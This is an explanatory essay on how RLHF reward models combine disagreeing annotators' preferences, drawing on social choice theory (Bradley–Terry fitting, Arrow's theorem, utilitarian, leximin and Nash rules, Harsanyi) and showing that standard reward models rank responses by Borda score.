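# What reward models need to know about people's preferences to aggregate feedback fairly

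## From many people's feedback to one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it when people can recognise a good output but can't specify exactly what makes it good. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025, updated November 2026) describes it as one part of "post-training", which follows a language model's initial training to predict text. For mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer, developers now also train on the results of those checks. Human preferences matter most for tone, manner and other qualities that no program can easily verify.

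The method relies on a reward model, which is trained on many people's judgments to give each response to a prompt a single numerical score. How the model combines those judgments matters little when people agree, but when they disagree, the score has to favour some of them over others. Social choice theory, a field shared by economics, philosophy and computer science, studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, a question much older than AI. Many of its results concern what one must know about people to combine their preferences in a particular way.

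### How the training works

Developers start with a language model already trained to answer questions. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Annotators may be hired workers or ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers side by side. Some developers also use other AI models as judges, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest systems is unknown.

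Some early projects had annotators compare two responses on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. But developers reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model, discarding the annotators' reports of how much better one response was.

The next step is to fit the reward model to the choices. Developers usually take a language model and alter its final layer so that it outputs one number, the score $r$. To connect scores with choices they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of choosing response $a$ over response $b$ is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

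$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Under this formula, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

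Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Add a constant $c$ to both, and the same factor appears above and below the line and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r(a)+c}}{e^{r(a)+c} + e^{r(b)+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{r(a)}}{e^{c}\,(e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)})} = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

No number of comparisons can therefore determine $c$, which may differ for every prompt, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A score of 5 for an answer about medicine and a score of 2 for a poem do not show that the answer is better than the poem. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Doubling the scores, however, turns a lead of one point into a lead of two, which raises the predicted probability that people choose the higher-scoring answer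 from 73% to 88%. People's choices therefore do fix the size of the gaps between scores for the same prompt, in a unit that reflects how predictably people choose.

Finally, developers train the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. They look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

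The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model with which the process began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those that people compared, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

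$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels here too, because the probabilities must sum to one. The arbitrary constant therefore does no harm in training a single policy on a single reward, but it becomes a problem in comparing scores between people.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula for choices and optimizes the same objective, so it has the same difficulty with disagreement.

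### One score for people who disagree

In one of Lambert's examples, a user writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warm reply first acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests one quick practice run followed by rest. Both give sound advice, but some people would find the blunt reply bracing and the warm one cloying, while others would find the blunt one dismissive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels, unlike labels in a mathematical dataset, are not ground truth, because "two reasonable annotators may disagree".

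Suppose that 100 annotators each compare the two replies once, and 60 choose the warm one. If the reward model can give each reply whatever score fits best, the warm reply ends up ahead by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41 points. Two different populations could have produced this result. In one, everyone slightly prefers the warm reply and would pick it about 60% of the time. Fitting a score is then ordinary statistical estimation, because each choice is noisy evidence of a shared opinion and more data give a better estimate of it. In the other population, 60 people would always pick the warm reply and 40 would always pick the blunt one. More data would give a better estimate of the split, but no amount of data would determine how to weigh the 60 against the 40. The recorded choices and fitted scores would be the same even if the 40 detested the warm reply while the 60 hardly cared which one they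 got.

Training the policy can then make it give the reply that a modest majority prefers almost every time. If these were the only two replies, the reference model produced them equally often, and $\beta$ were 0.1, the trained policy would give the warm reply about 98% of the time. That would suit nearly everybody in the first population, but in the second, 40 people out of 100 would almost never get the reply they prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the general point that policy training can magnify aggregation errors that looked minor in the scores.

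In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) separate two problems that a reward model has to solve at once. It must generalise from the responses people have judged to responses nobody has seen, and it must decide how to combine different people's judgments. They found that research had concentrated almost entirely on generalisation. The usual approach, they write, treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes the reward model as performing "an act of aggregation" when the disagreement is real.

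Developers can't avoid the second problem, because any procedure that turns conflicting judgments into one score follows some rule, and different rules can give different answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known voting rules produce three different winners. Under ideal conditions, the standard reward model in effect ranks responses by how often a random person would prefer them to a random alternative. That rule is debatable, and a developer who thinks only of fitting data has chosen it without noticing.

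### What one can know about people's preferences

People arguing over such rules need a way to describe what each person thinks of each response. They usually use a utility, a number for how good a response is for one person, or how good that person thinks it is. The second meaning matters because annotators often judge responses that someone else will receive. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, calls preferences about what other people get "nosy" and gives the example of not wanting others to see instructions for building a bomb.

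Two annotators, Ines and Tom, compare the two replies to the nervous speaker. *Ordinal information* is only which of two responses a person prefers, not by how much. Here, Ines prefers the warm reply and Tom prefers the blunt one. *Cardinal information* adds how large one of a person's preferences is relative to another. Ines's preference for the warm reply over the blunt one is three times as large as her preference for the blunt one over no reply, while Tom's preference for the blunt reply over the warm one is smaller than his preference for the warm one over no reply. Each person still has a separate scale, so neither kind of information shows whether Ines's preferences are stronger than Tom's.

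Two kinds of connection are possible. Under *unit comparability*, we can compare different people's gains and losses. For example, we can say that Ines would gain twice as much from a switch to the warm reply as Tom would lose. Under *level comparability*, we can compare how well off different people are, and say that Ines with the blunt reply is worse off than Tom with the warm one. Neither kind implies the other. Somebody might know that Ines has more at stake than Tom in the choice of reply without knowing which of them the chatbot serves better overall.

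The *informational basis* of an aggregation rule is the set of facts about people's utilities that the rule may use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* makes this precise by specifying when two sets of utility numbers contain the same information, as lengths in centimetres and inches do, and requiring the rule to give the same collective ranking for both. If only ordinal information counts, the rule must ignore any change to a person's numbers that preserves their order. If units are comparable between people, the rule need only ignore changes that multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive factor and add a constant, which may differ from person to person. If levels are comparable as well, the constant must also be the same for everyone.

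These distinctions became central to the field because of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, notes that theorists had for over a quarter of a century seen comparisons between people as a way around the theorem.

Such comparisons are hard to justify. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) quotes Luce and Raiffa's 1957 remark that there seems to be no "outside thing" against which two people could both measure their utilities. The paper looks for conditions under which something could serve as that measure. In its simplest example, an extra unit of some commodity raises everyone's utility by exactly one, so every gain or loss can be stated in amounts of that commodity. Even then,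 the choice of common unit may not be neutral, since several can exist and the resulting sums will generally rank the options differently. A click on the better of two replies doesn't provide any common unit.

### What "fairly" can mean

People who call for fair aggregation may mean different things. One is *equal treatment of every person*, which requires that if two annotators swapped preferences, the result should stay the same. The usual training procedure does not guarantee this because it gives equal weight to each comparison, so somebody who labels 500 pairs has fifty times the weight of somebody who labels 10. Dai and Fleisig add that each annotator sees only a small part of the possible responses and that annotators may not represent the wider population. A developer can correct the unequal weighting of annotators without knowing their utilities, using only a record of who made which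 choice.

Another aim is *respect for unanimous preferences*. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get the higher score. Rankings are enough to state this requirement, but a reward model can still fail it because all its scores depend on the same parameters, so a change that improves the fit on one pair shifts the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in a simplified linear reward model, the best overall fit can score a pair in the opposite order to the one all annotators prefer.

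The remaining two aims concern how well off people end up. *High average utility* means making everybody's total gains, minus their total losses, as large as possible. *Protection of those who do worst* gives priority to the person or group with the lowest utility. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing a response that gives everybody a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but anyone who gives priority to the worst-off will choose the first.

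These two aims also need different information. If Ines's utilities are 3 for the warm reply and 1 for the blunt one, and Tom's are 4 and 5, both aims favour the warm reply. The table shows what happens when we change Tom's numbers without changing his preferences or their relative sizes.

| Tom's utilities (warm, blunt) | Sum (warm, blunt) | Lowest utility (warm, blunt) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 7, 6: warm wins | 3, 1: warm wins |
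| multiplied by 10: 40, 50 | 43, 51: blunt wins | 3, 1: warm wins |
| lowered by 10: −6, −5 | −3, −4: warm wins | −6, −5: blunt wins |

Stretching Tom's scale reverses the ranking by total utility, so maximising average utility requires knowing how Tom's units compare with Ines's. Shifting his scale leaves that ranking unchanged but reverses the ranking by the worst-off person's utility, so protecting the worst-off requires knowing how their levels compare. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't determine this kind of shift. Two reward models, one fitted to Ines's choices and one to Tom's, would each include an arbitrary constant, and no further choices between responses could show which person was worse off.

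A developer who promises to aggregate feedback fairly must therefore support factual claims about people as well as moral ones, and how much the developer needs to know depends on the kind of fairness promised. For any method of pooling feedback, one can ask what it observes about people, how it assumes they can be compared, and whether its data support that assumption.

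## Which aggregation rules need which comparisons between people

Rescaling Tom's utilities could reverse either the ranking by total utility or the ranking by the worst-off person. For each informational basis, social choice theorists look for all the rules that keep the same ranking under every rescaling the basis permits.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen set up this framework in 1970. Arrow had worked only with people's rankings, while Sen's *social welfare functional* starts from a list of utilities, one number $u_i(x)$ for each person $i$ and option $x$. The more rescalings of these numbers a rule has to ignore, the less information it can use from them. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) gives a formula for the number of possible patterns. Leaving out ties, three people's separate rankings of three options can form 216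 patterns. If we can also compare how well off different people are, there are 362,880.

### One example, several winners

Three people have these utilities for three options:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 12 | 18 | 108 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

Persons 1 and 2 rank A first, C second and B last, while person 3 has the opposite ranking. Majority voting picks A, which beats each rival by two votes to one. The Borda rule also picks A. It gives an option one point each time a person ranks another option below it, so A gets four points, C three and B two. Dividing these points by the maximum of six gives the Borda score, which is the probability that a random person prefers the option to a random alternative. The standard reward model ranks options by this score under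 ideal conditions. The sum of the three utilities is highest for B because person 3 gains so much from it, and the product is also highest for B. *Maximin* picks the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility, which is C.

Now change the numbers without changing anybody's ranking:

| Change | Sum picks | Product picks | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | C |
| Divide person 3's utilities by 4 | A | B | B |
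| Add 20 to person 3's utilities | B | A | A |
| Replace 12 by 5.5 | C | C | C |

Majority voting and Borda pick A in every row. As with Tom's numbers, the division changes which option has the highest sum, but adding 20 doesn't. Adding 20 does change which option has the highest product, but the division doesn't, since dividing one person's utilities by four divides every product by four. The last change keeps all nine numbers in the same order, so it can't affect maximin, but it removes the large gain that made B the best option by sum and by product.

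### What each kind of information allows

The next table lists the main informational bases. In the formulas, $b$ and $b_i$ are positive numbers, and a subscript means that the number or function may differ from person to person.

| What the rule may use | Rescalings it must ignore | Rules that survive | If everyone must count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utilities, no comparison | $\phi_i(u_i)$, each $\phi_i$ increasing | Dictatorship | None |
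| Cardinal utilities, no comparison | $a_i + b_i u_i$ | Dictatorship | None |
| Cardinal utilities, comparable units | $a_i + b\,u_i$ | Weighted sums | The plain sum |
| Ordinal utilities, comparable levels | $\phi(u_i)$, one increasing $\phi$ for all | The utility of one person, picked by name or by position | The utility at one position, such as the lowest; leximin |
| Cardinal utilities, comparable units and levels | $a + b\,u_i$ | A wide family, including all weighted sums and maximin | Averages adjusted for inequality; leximin |
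| Ratio scale, no comparison of units | $b_i u_i$, with all $u_i > 0$ | Weighted products | The Nash product |

Besides the rescalings, each row assumes that the rule works for every possible list of utilities. The rule must also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two, and some version of the Pareto condition, under which an option everyone prefers ranks higher. Several rows also need technical assumptions, such as continuity, which stops tiny changes in the numbers from reversing a clear ranking.

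Suppose that two options must tie whenever every person has the same utility for both. Together with independence and an unrestricted domain, this condition implies that a single ranking of lists of utilities, with one number per person, settles every comparison. This is a known result, restated in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*. If each person had the same utility for a true answer as for a false one, the rule would have to rank the two answers equally. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the numbers could measure people's opportunities or life expectancy instead of their satisfaction. But whatever the numbers measure, nothing else about the options can affect the ranking.

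### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Arrow's theorem covers the first row. It applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, and it says that no rule can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings people have.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
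- *Pareto.* If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the first condition. If one person ranks x above y above z, a second ranks y above z above x, and a third ranks z above x above y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. The Borda rule fails the second condition. In the three-person example, it puts A ahead of C by four points to three. If person 3 moves B from the top of their list to the middle, A and C tie, even though nobody has changed how they rank A against C.

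d'Aspremont and Gevers prove the general result by way of weighted sums. Since each person's zero point is arbitrary, subtracting a person's utility for y from that person's utilities for both x and y makes no difference. The choice between x and y can therefore depend only on the list of gains and losses in moving from y to x. Call such a list acceptable if the collective ranking treats the move as no worse than staying put. A gain for everyone is acceptable by the Pareto condition. Two acceptable moves in a row make another acceptable move, and so does an acceptable move scaled up or down, because units are arbitrary too. Geometrically, the acceptable lists form a convex cone, which must lie on one side of some flat surface through zero. That surface supplies a weight $\lambda_i \geq 0$ for each person, with at least one weight above zero, such that a move is an improvement whenever the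 weighted sum of gains and losses is positive.

Now suppose that Ines and Tom both have positive weights, and that a move benefits Ines and harms Tom only slightly, so the weighted sum is positive and the move is an improvement. If we stretch Tom's scale enough, his loss outweighs her gain and the same move becomes a change for the worse. But stretching Tom's scale was supposed to make no difference, so only one person can have a positive weight, and that person is a dictator.

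The proof uses only rescalings of the form $a_i + b_i u_i$, from the second row of the table. It therefore also establishes Sen's extension, that cardinal utilities don't escape Arrow's conclusion if nobody can compare them between people. Cardinal utilities contain far more information than rankings, but Roberts explains why the extra information doesn't help. The relative size of a person's preferences involves at least three options, and under independence the rule can use only two. In the example, person 3's preference for B over C is twice as large as the preference for C over A. But a rule that has to rank B and C without using A has only the numbers 12 and 4, and because a permitted rescaling can turn these into 5 and 4 or into 1,000 and 0, it can use only their order. A developer who learned the exact relative sizes of each annotator's own preferences would still face Arrow's conclusion,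 unless the developer gave up independence or found a way to compare annotators.

### Comparable units and the sum

If gains and losses are comparable between people, the last step of the proof fails, because stretching Tom's scale alone is no longer allowed. The weighted sums remain possible, but some people's weights can still be zero, so a dictatorship is possible too. Requiring equal treatment makes all the weights equal and leaves only the plain sum. D'Aspremont and Gevers first published this central result on utilitarian welfare in 1977.

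The proof uses an argument by the mathematician John Milnor that needs only arithmetic. Suppose option A has utilities (5, 5, 0) and option D has utilities (3, 3, 4). Both add up to 10. Equal treatment means it doesn't matter which person has which number, so sorting the lists into (0, 5, 5) and (3, 3, 4) doesn't change how the options rank. Since zero points are arbitrary, subtracting the same amount from one position in both lists doesn't change the ranking either. Subtracting the smaller number in each position leaves (0, 2, 1) and (3, 0, 0). Sorting again gives (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 3), and subtracting again gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These are the same list in a different order, so A and D must tie. The procedure works for any two lists with equal totals. If the totals differ, the Pareto condition favours the list with the larger total.

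The result requires more than knowing who cares more. In the move from A to B, person 3 gains 12 and persons 1 and 2 lose 2 each. Someone who knew only that person 3's gain was larger than either loss couldn't tell whether it was larger than both together. Roberts proves that if the only information is an ordering of people's gains and losses, and the rule may use that ordering only for the two options being compared, the remaining rule adds up the utilities of two people and ignores everyone else. Comparing person 3's gain with the combined losses requires other options to measure against. If some option gave person 3 a utility of 2, the step from 0 to 2 would equal person 1's loss, and one could then compare the rest of the gain with person 2's loss. Theorists who start with utility numbers usually take this way of measuring for granted.

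A low weight also can't stop someone with a very large scale from dominating a sum. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that weighs the verdicts of two ethical theories as if they were people. One theory has a weight of 0.99 and rates the two possible actions −1 and −2. The other has a weight of 0.01 and rates them −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted sums are −100.99 and −11.98, which favours the second action even though the theory with 99 per cent of the weight prefers the first. That may be right if the stakes really are that much larger under the second theory, but it is arbitrary if the numbers only reflect how someone happened to write the theory down.

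### Comparable levels and the worst-off

When only utility levels are comparable between people, a rule cannot add utilities, as replacing 12 with 5.5 showed. It has to value each option by the utility of one person, selected either by name or by rank from worst off to best off. Equal treatment rules out selection by name. The remaining rules include maximin, but also the rule that uses the best-off person's utility and the one that uses the median, which would pick A in the example. According to Roberts, only maximin also meets the condition that people with lower utility count at least as much as people with higher utility.

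Maximin has an awkward feature. It treats (4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 9) as equally good, although moving to the second would help somebody and harm nobody. *Leximin* repairs this by comparing the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on up the list. For three or more people, d'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin from comparable levels and four other conditions:

- An option is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.
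- For any two people, there is at least one conflict between them in which neither automatically prevails.
- In at least one conflict between a better-off and a worse-off person, the rule doesn't favour the better-off one.
- People who are indifferent between two options have no effect on how those two rank.

Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off, although none of these conditions mentions it. In the example, leximin ranks C above B, even though moving from B to C gains persons 1 and 2 only 1 each and loses person 3 8. It would do the same if person 3 lost 8,000, as long as they still ended up with 4. The reason is partly ethical and partly that a rule without information about the sizes of gains and losses can't let a large loss outweigh a small gain.

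Comparing both units and levels allows compromises, such as a mixture of the average utility and the lowest utility. If the lowest has weight $\gamma$ and the average $1-\gamma$, option B scores $6 - 3\gamma$ and option C always scores 4, so C wins once $\gamma$ exceeds two thirds. These mixtures violate the last of the four conditions above, because a person who is indifferent between two options may still be the worst-off in one of them. D'Aspremont and Gevers report that, under that condition, full comparability leaves little more than weighted sums, leximin and its mirror image, which puts the best-off first.

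Even full comparability, which Roberts says economists tend to regard as rich information, limits what a rule can do. If (10, 10) is as good as (8, 14), then it must also be as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18), because rescaling everyone's utilities in the same way turns one comparison into another. The rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. It also can't distinguish a population in misery from one in comfort, since adding a constant to everyone's utility must leave the ranking unchanged.

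### A zero point and the product

The product survives when each person's unit is arbitrary but the zero is not. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if all utilities are above zero, then continuity, a strict Pareto condition and invariance to separate changes of unit leave only products of the form $\prod_i u_i^{\lambda_i}$. Taking logarithms makes the reason plain. Multiplying a person's utility by $b_i$ adds the constant $\ln b_i$ to its logarithm, and a product of utilities becomes a sum of logarithms, so the result about weighted sums applies. Equal treatment makes the exponents equal and gives the *Nash product*, which the mathematician John Nash introduced for bargaining. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover person 3's zero for A in the example, but with 0.1 in its place all the winners stay the same.)

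The table lists the product as needing no comparison between people, but it does need a meaningful zero for each person. In bargaining, this zero is what each party gets if there is no agreement, and the product multiplies people's gains over that point. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, derives the product from cardinal utilities without comparison by relaxing independence, so that the rule may also depend on one fixed benchmark. Its example is a power grid that can't take all the solar power its users generate. If the operator knows how much each lost unit harms each user, it can use the sum. If this harm differs between users in ways the operator can't verify, the tutorial recommends the product, with a complete cut-off as the benchmark.

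A complete cut-off is a natural worst case for a solar panel, but the right benchmark for a chatbot's reply is less obvious. It could be no reply, a refusal or an older model's reply. The choice matters because adding 20 to person 3's utilities, which amounts to choosing a much worse benchmark for that person, changed the option with the highest product from B to A.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its hidden weights

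In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived weighted sums in a way that seems to need no comparison between people. His aggregation theorem concerns choices under risk. If a person's preferences between lotteries meet the consistency conditions set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. For example, if a person is indifferent between the blunt reply and a coin toss between the warm reply and no reply, the number for the blunt reply is halfway between the other two. These von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are cardinal, but each person's zero and unit remain arbitrary.

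Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences and the collective ranking of lotteries all meet the conditions, and that two lotteries tie in the collective ranking if everyone is indifferent between them. It follows that the collective ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, $\sum_i \lambda_i u_i$. The indifference assumption means that a lottery's collective value can depend only on people's utilities for it. Both the collective value and the individual utilities are averages over the lottery's possible outcomes, and a function that always turns averages into averages has to be linear. These assumptions allow zero or negative weights, which a stronger Pareto condition rules out.

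This doesn't contradict Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi's weights may change when the scales do. If everybody in the three-person example has a weight of 1, B wins. If we divide person 3's utilities by four and multiply person 3's weight by four, B still wins. If we divide the utilities but keep the weight at 1, A wins. All three calculations are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, which guarantees that weights exist but gives no method for finding them. Choosing the weights implicitly compares person 3 with the others.

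Giving people equal weight also requires comparing their utilities. Treating "5 for Ines and 1 for Tom" as exactly as good as the reverse assumes that a 5 means the same for both. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if a ranking of utility lists doesn't depend on who has which number and doesn't change when people's utilities are rescaled separately, all options tie.

Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe a person's choices between lotteries and don't necessarily measure how well off the person is. Suppose people are cautious, so their utilities are the square roots of their well-being. An option that gives two people well-being of 16 and 0 has a total of 16, and one that gives them 9 and 4 has a total of 13. But the utilities add up to 4 and 5, respectively. Harsanyi's sum would then rank the option with less total well-being higher,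 which isn't utilitarianism as its founders understood it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen considered the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem", a way of writing a ranking as a sum. They add that economists who disliked utilitarianism tended to accept this critique without examining it much, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

Defenders of Harsanyi have replied in several ways. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, denies that "well-being" has an independent, precise quantitative meaning against which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities could be checked. If Greaves is right, the square roots in the example presuppose a scale that nobody has defined. The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse appealed to the formal theory of measurement. Weymark (2005) conceded in *Measurement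 Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that they had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he still found the proposal inadequate on normative grounds. Caradonna and Raines show that when preferences are varied enough, von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and their normalised logarithms are essentially the only utilities that share a common unit, as they define it, though this leaves a choice between units.

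Greaves's reply seems the strongest of these, but it concerns what each person's scale means. Even if it succeeds completely, it doesn't settle how to weight people against each other. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016) address this explicitly by starting from a single ordering that already contains the comparisons between people. They prove that this ordering determines the collective ranking.

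### Four ways out of the impossibility

The most direct way to escape Arrow's theorem is to use richer information, and the results above show that this works if the information exists. The framework doesn't supply that information. Caradonna and Raines repeat a common criticism that it takes comparisons between people as given without explaining how anyone could justify them. Arrow suggested basing them on "extended sympathy", which means judging, for example, that it is better to be oneself in one situation than somebody else in another. Sen accepted that there is no agreed procedure for inferring such comparisons from people's behaviour.

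Rough comparisons may be enough, however. Sen's example, which Roberts quotes, is that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the other Romans' combined losses. Sen proposed considering every exchange rate between people's units that one can't exclude, and ranking two options only if all of these rates give the same ranking. In the three-person example, if nobody's unit is worth more than twice anybody else's, B has the highest total at every permitted rate. If persons 1 and 2 have the same unit, A overtakes B only when person 3's unit is worth less than a third of theirs. So a developer might need only bounds on the exchange rates between annotators that are tight enough to make the decision.

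A second escape is to *restrict the preferences* that the rule has to handle. If the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting gives a consistent ranking with no cycles. The three-person example fits this pattern, with the options in the order A, C, B, and majorities rank A above C and C above B. But person 3 still loses 12 so that two others can gain 2 each. The assumption about preferences is also doubtful for chatbot replies, which differ in length, tone, accuracy and caution all at once.

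*Dropping independence* lets a rule use other options as evidence about the two being compared. Roberts interprets the Borda rule this way, as an estimate of the utilitarian sum. A utilitarian who knows only people's rankings has no reason to think that one step in a ranking is larger than another, so they might count every step as one unit. In the example the estimate is poor, since it puts A first and B last while the true totals put B first and A last. d'Aspremont and Gevers give a more troubling case, in which three selfish people divide a cake. One of them always gets less than a third, and the other two share the rest equally. Two of the three people prefer whichever division gives the poorest person less, so the Borda rule and majority voting both select it. The Borda result also depends on which options are listed, so a developer who samples the responses for annotators to compare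 is helping to decide the ranking.

The last escape is to *randomise*, which gives up the demand for a single ranking. Picking one person at random and adopting their ranking treats everyone equally and respects unanimous preferences. The chance that A ends up above B is the share of people who prefer A to B, whatever they think of C. In the example, this gives A with probability two thirds, B with probability one third, and never C. More elaborate methods, such as maximal lotteries, choose the probabilities from majority margins. None of these methods needs comparisons between people. Randomising is also easy to put into practice, because a policy is already a set of probabilities.

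The economist Peter Diamond compared giving a benefit to one of two identical people with tossing a coin to decide who gets it. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the two options are equally good, because each outcome of the toss is as good as handing the benefit over. Many people find the coin toss fairer. d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss a third option, in which the coin decides whether both people get the benefit or neither does. Each person's chance and the expected total are the same as in Diamond's toss, but many people like this version best because the two always end up equally well off. Drawing lots between annotators resembles Diamond's toss, because everyone has an equal chance of deciding but only one person's ranking counts.

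## The standard reward model: pooled pairwise choices

The standard reward model ranks a fixed list of responses to a single prompt by Borda score if the developer has unlimited comparisons, every pair comes up equally often, and the model can give each response whatever score fits best.

### Why the fit produces Borda scores

Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer response $a$ to response $b$, and let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ be the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Fitting the scores means minimising

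$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\,\ln \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to $L$. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ if $a$ is compared once with every other response. The right side is the average number of wins $a$ would get from people's choices in those comparisons, which is its Borda score multiplied by the number of other responses. At the best fit, the two sides are equal for every response.

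We still need to show that a response with more wins gets a higher score. If we add ½ to both sides, as though each response were also compared with itself and tied, the left side becomes $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$ and the sum includes $a$ itself. This function is the same for every response and increases with $t$, so a response with a larger total must have a higher score. The scores keep the order of the Borda scores but not their spacing, because $f$ is curved.

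The result is much older than reward models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between the two totals to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 worked out how to rate players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did so in 1957. All of them assumed that the formula correctly described the underlying probabilities, which it generally doesn't when people disagree. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly its present form in 2009. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated it for reward models, where the people making the choices differ in ways the model has no data on. Because no finite score is high enough for a response that wins every comparison, they also added a small penalty on large scores and proved that the order stays the same.

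Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. For each response, we add the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other two. A gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and C gets 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. B therefore comes first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If we set C's score to zero, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A. The table compares people's choices with the fitted model's predictions.

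| Pair | People who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model matches each response's total but gets every pair wrong, and it puts B ahead of A even though the majority prefers A. Policy training enlarges B's small lead, as it did with the warm and blunt replies. Under the same assumptions, the trained policy gives B about 95% of the time. If the developer had never sampled C, A would have won by 60 to 40.

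Choosing B may be reasonable, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses, and they report a classic criticism that this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### Steps in a ranking as units of preference

The choice between A and B depends on how many steps apart each person ranks them. For 60% of people, A is one step above B. For the other 40%, A is two steps below B, because C lies between them. The balance is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, which is the gap between A's score of 1.2 and B's score of 1.4. Each person in the minority has twice as much influence on this choice as each person in the majority, only because of where they rank C.

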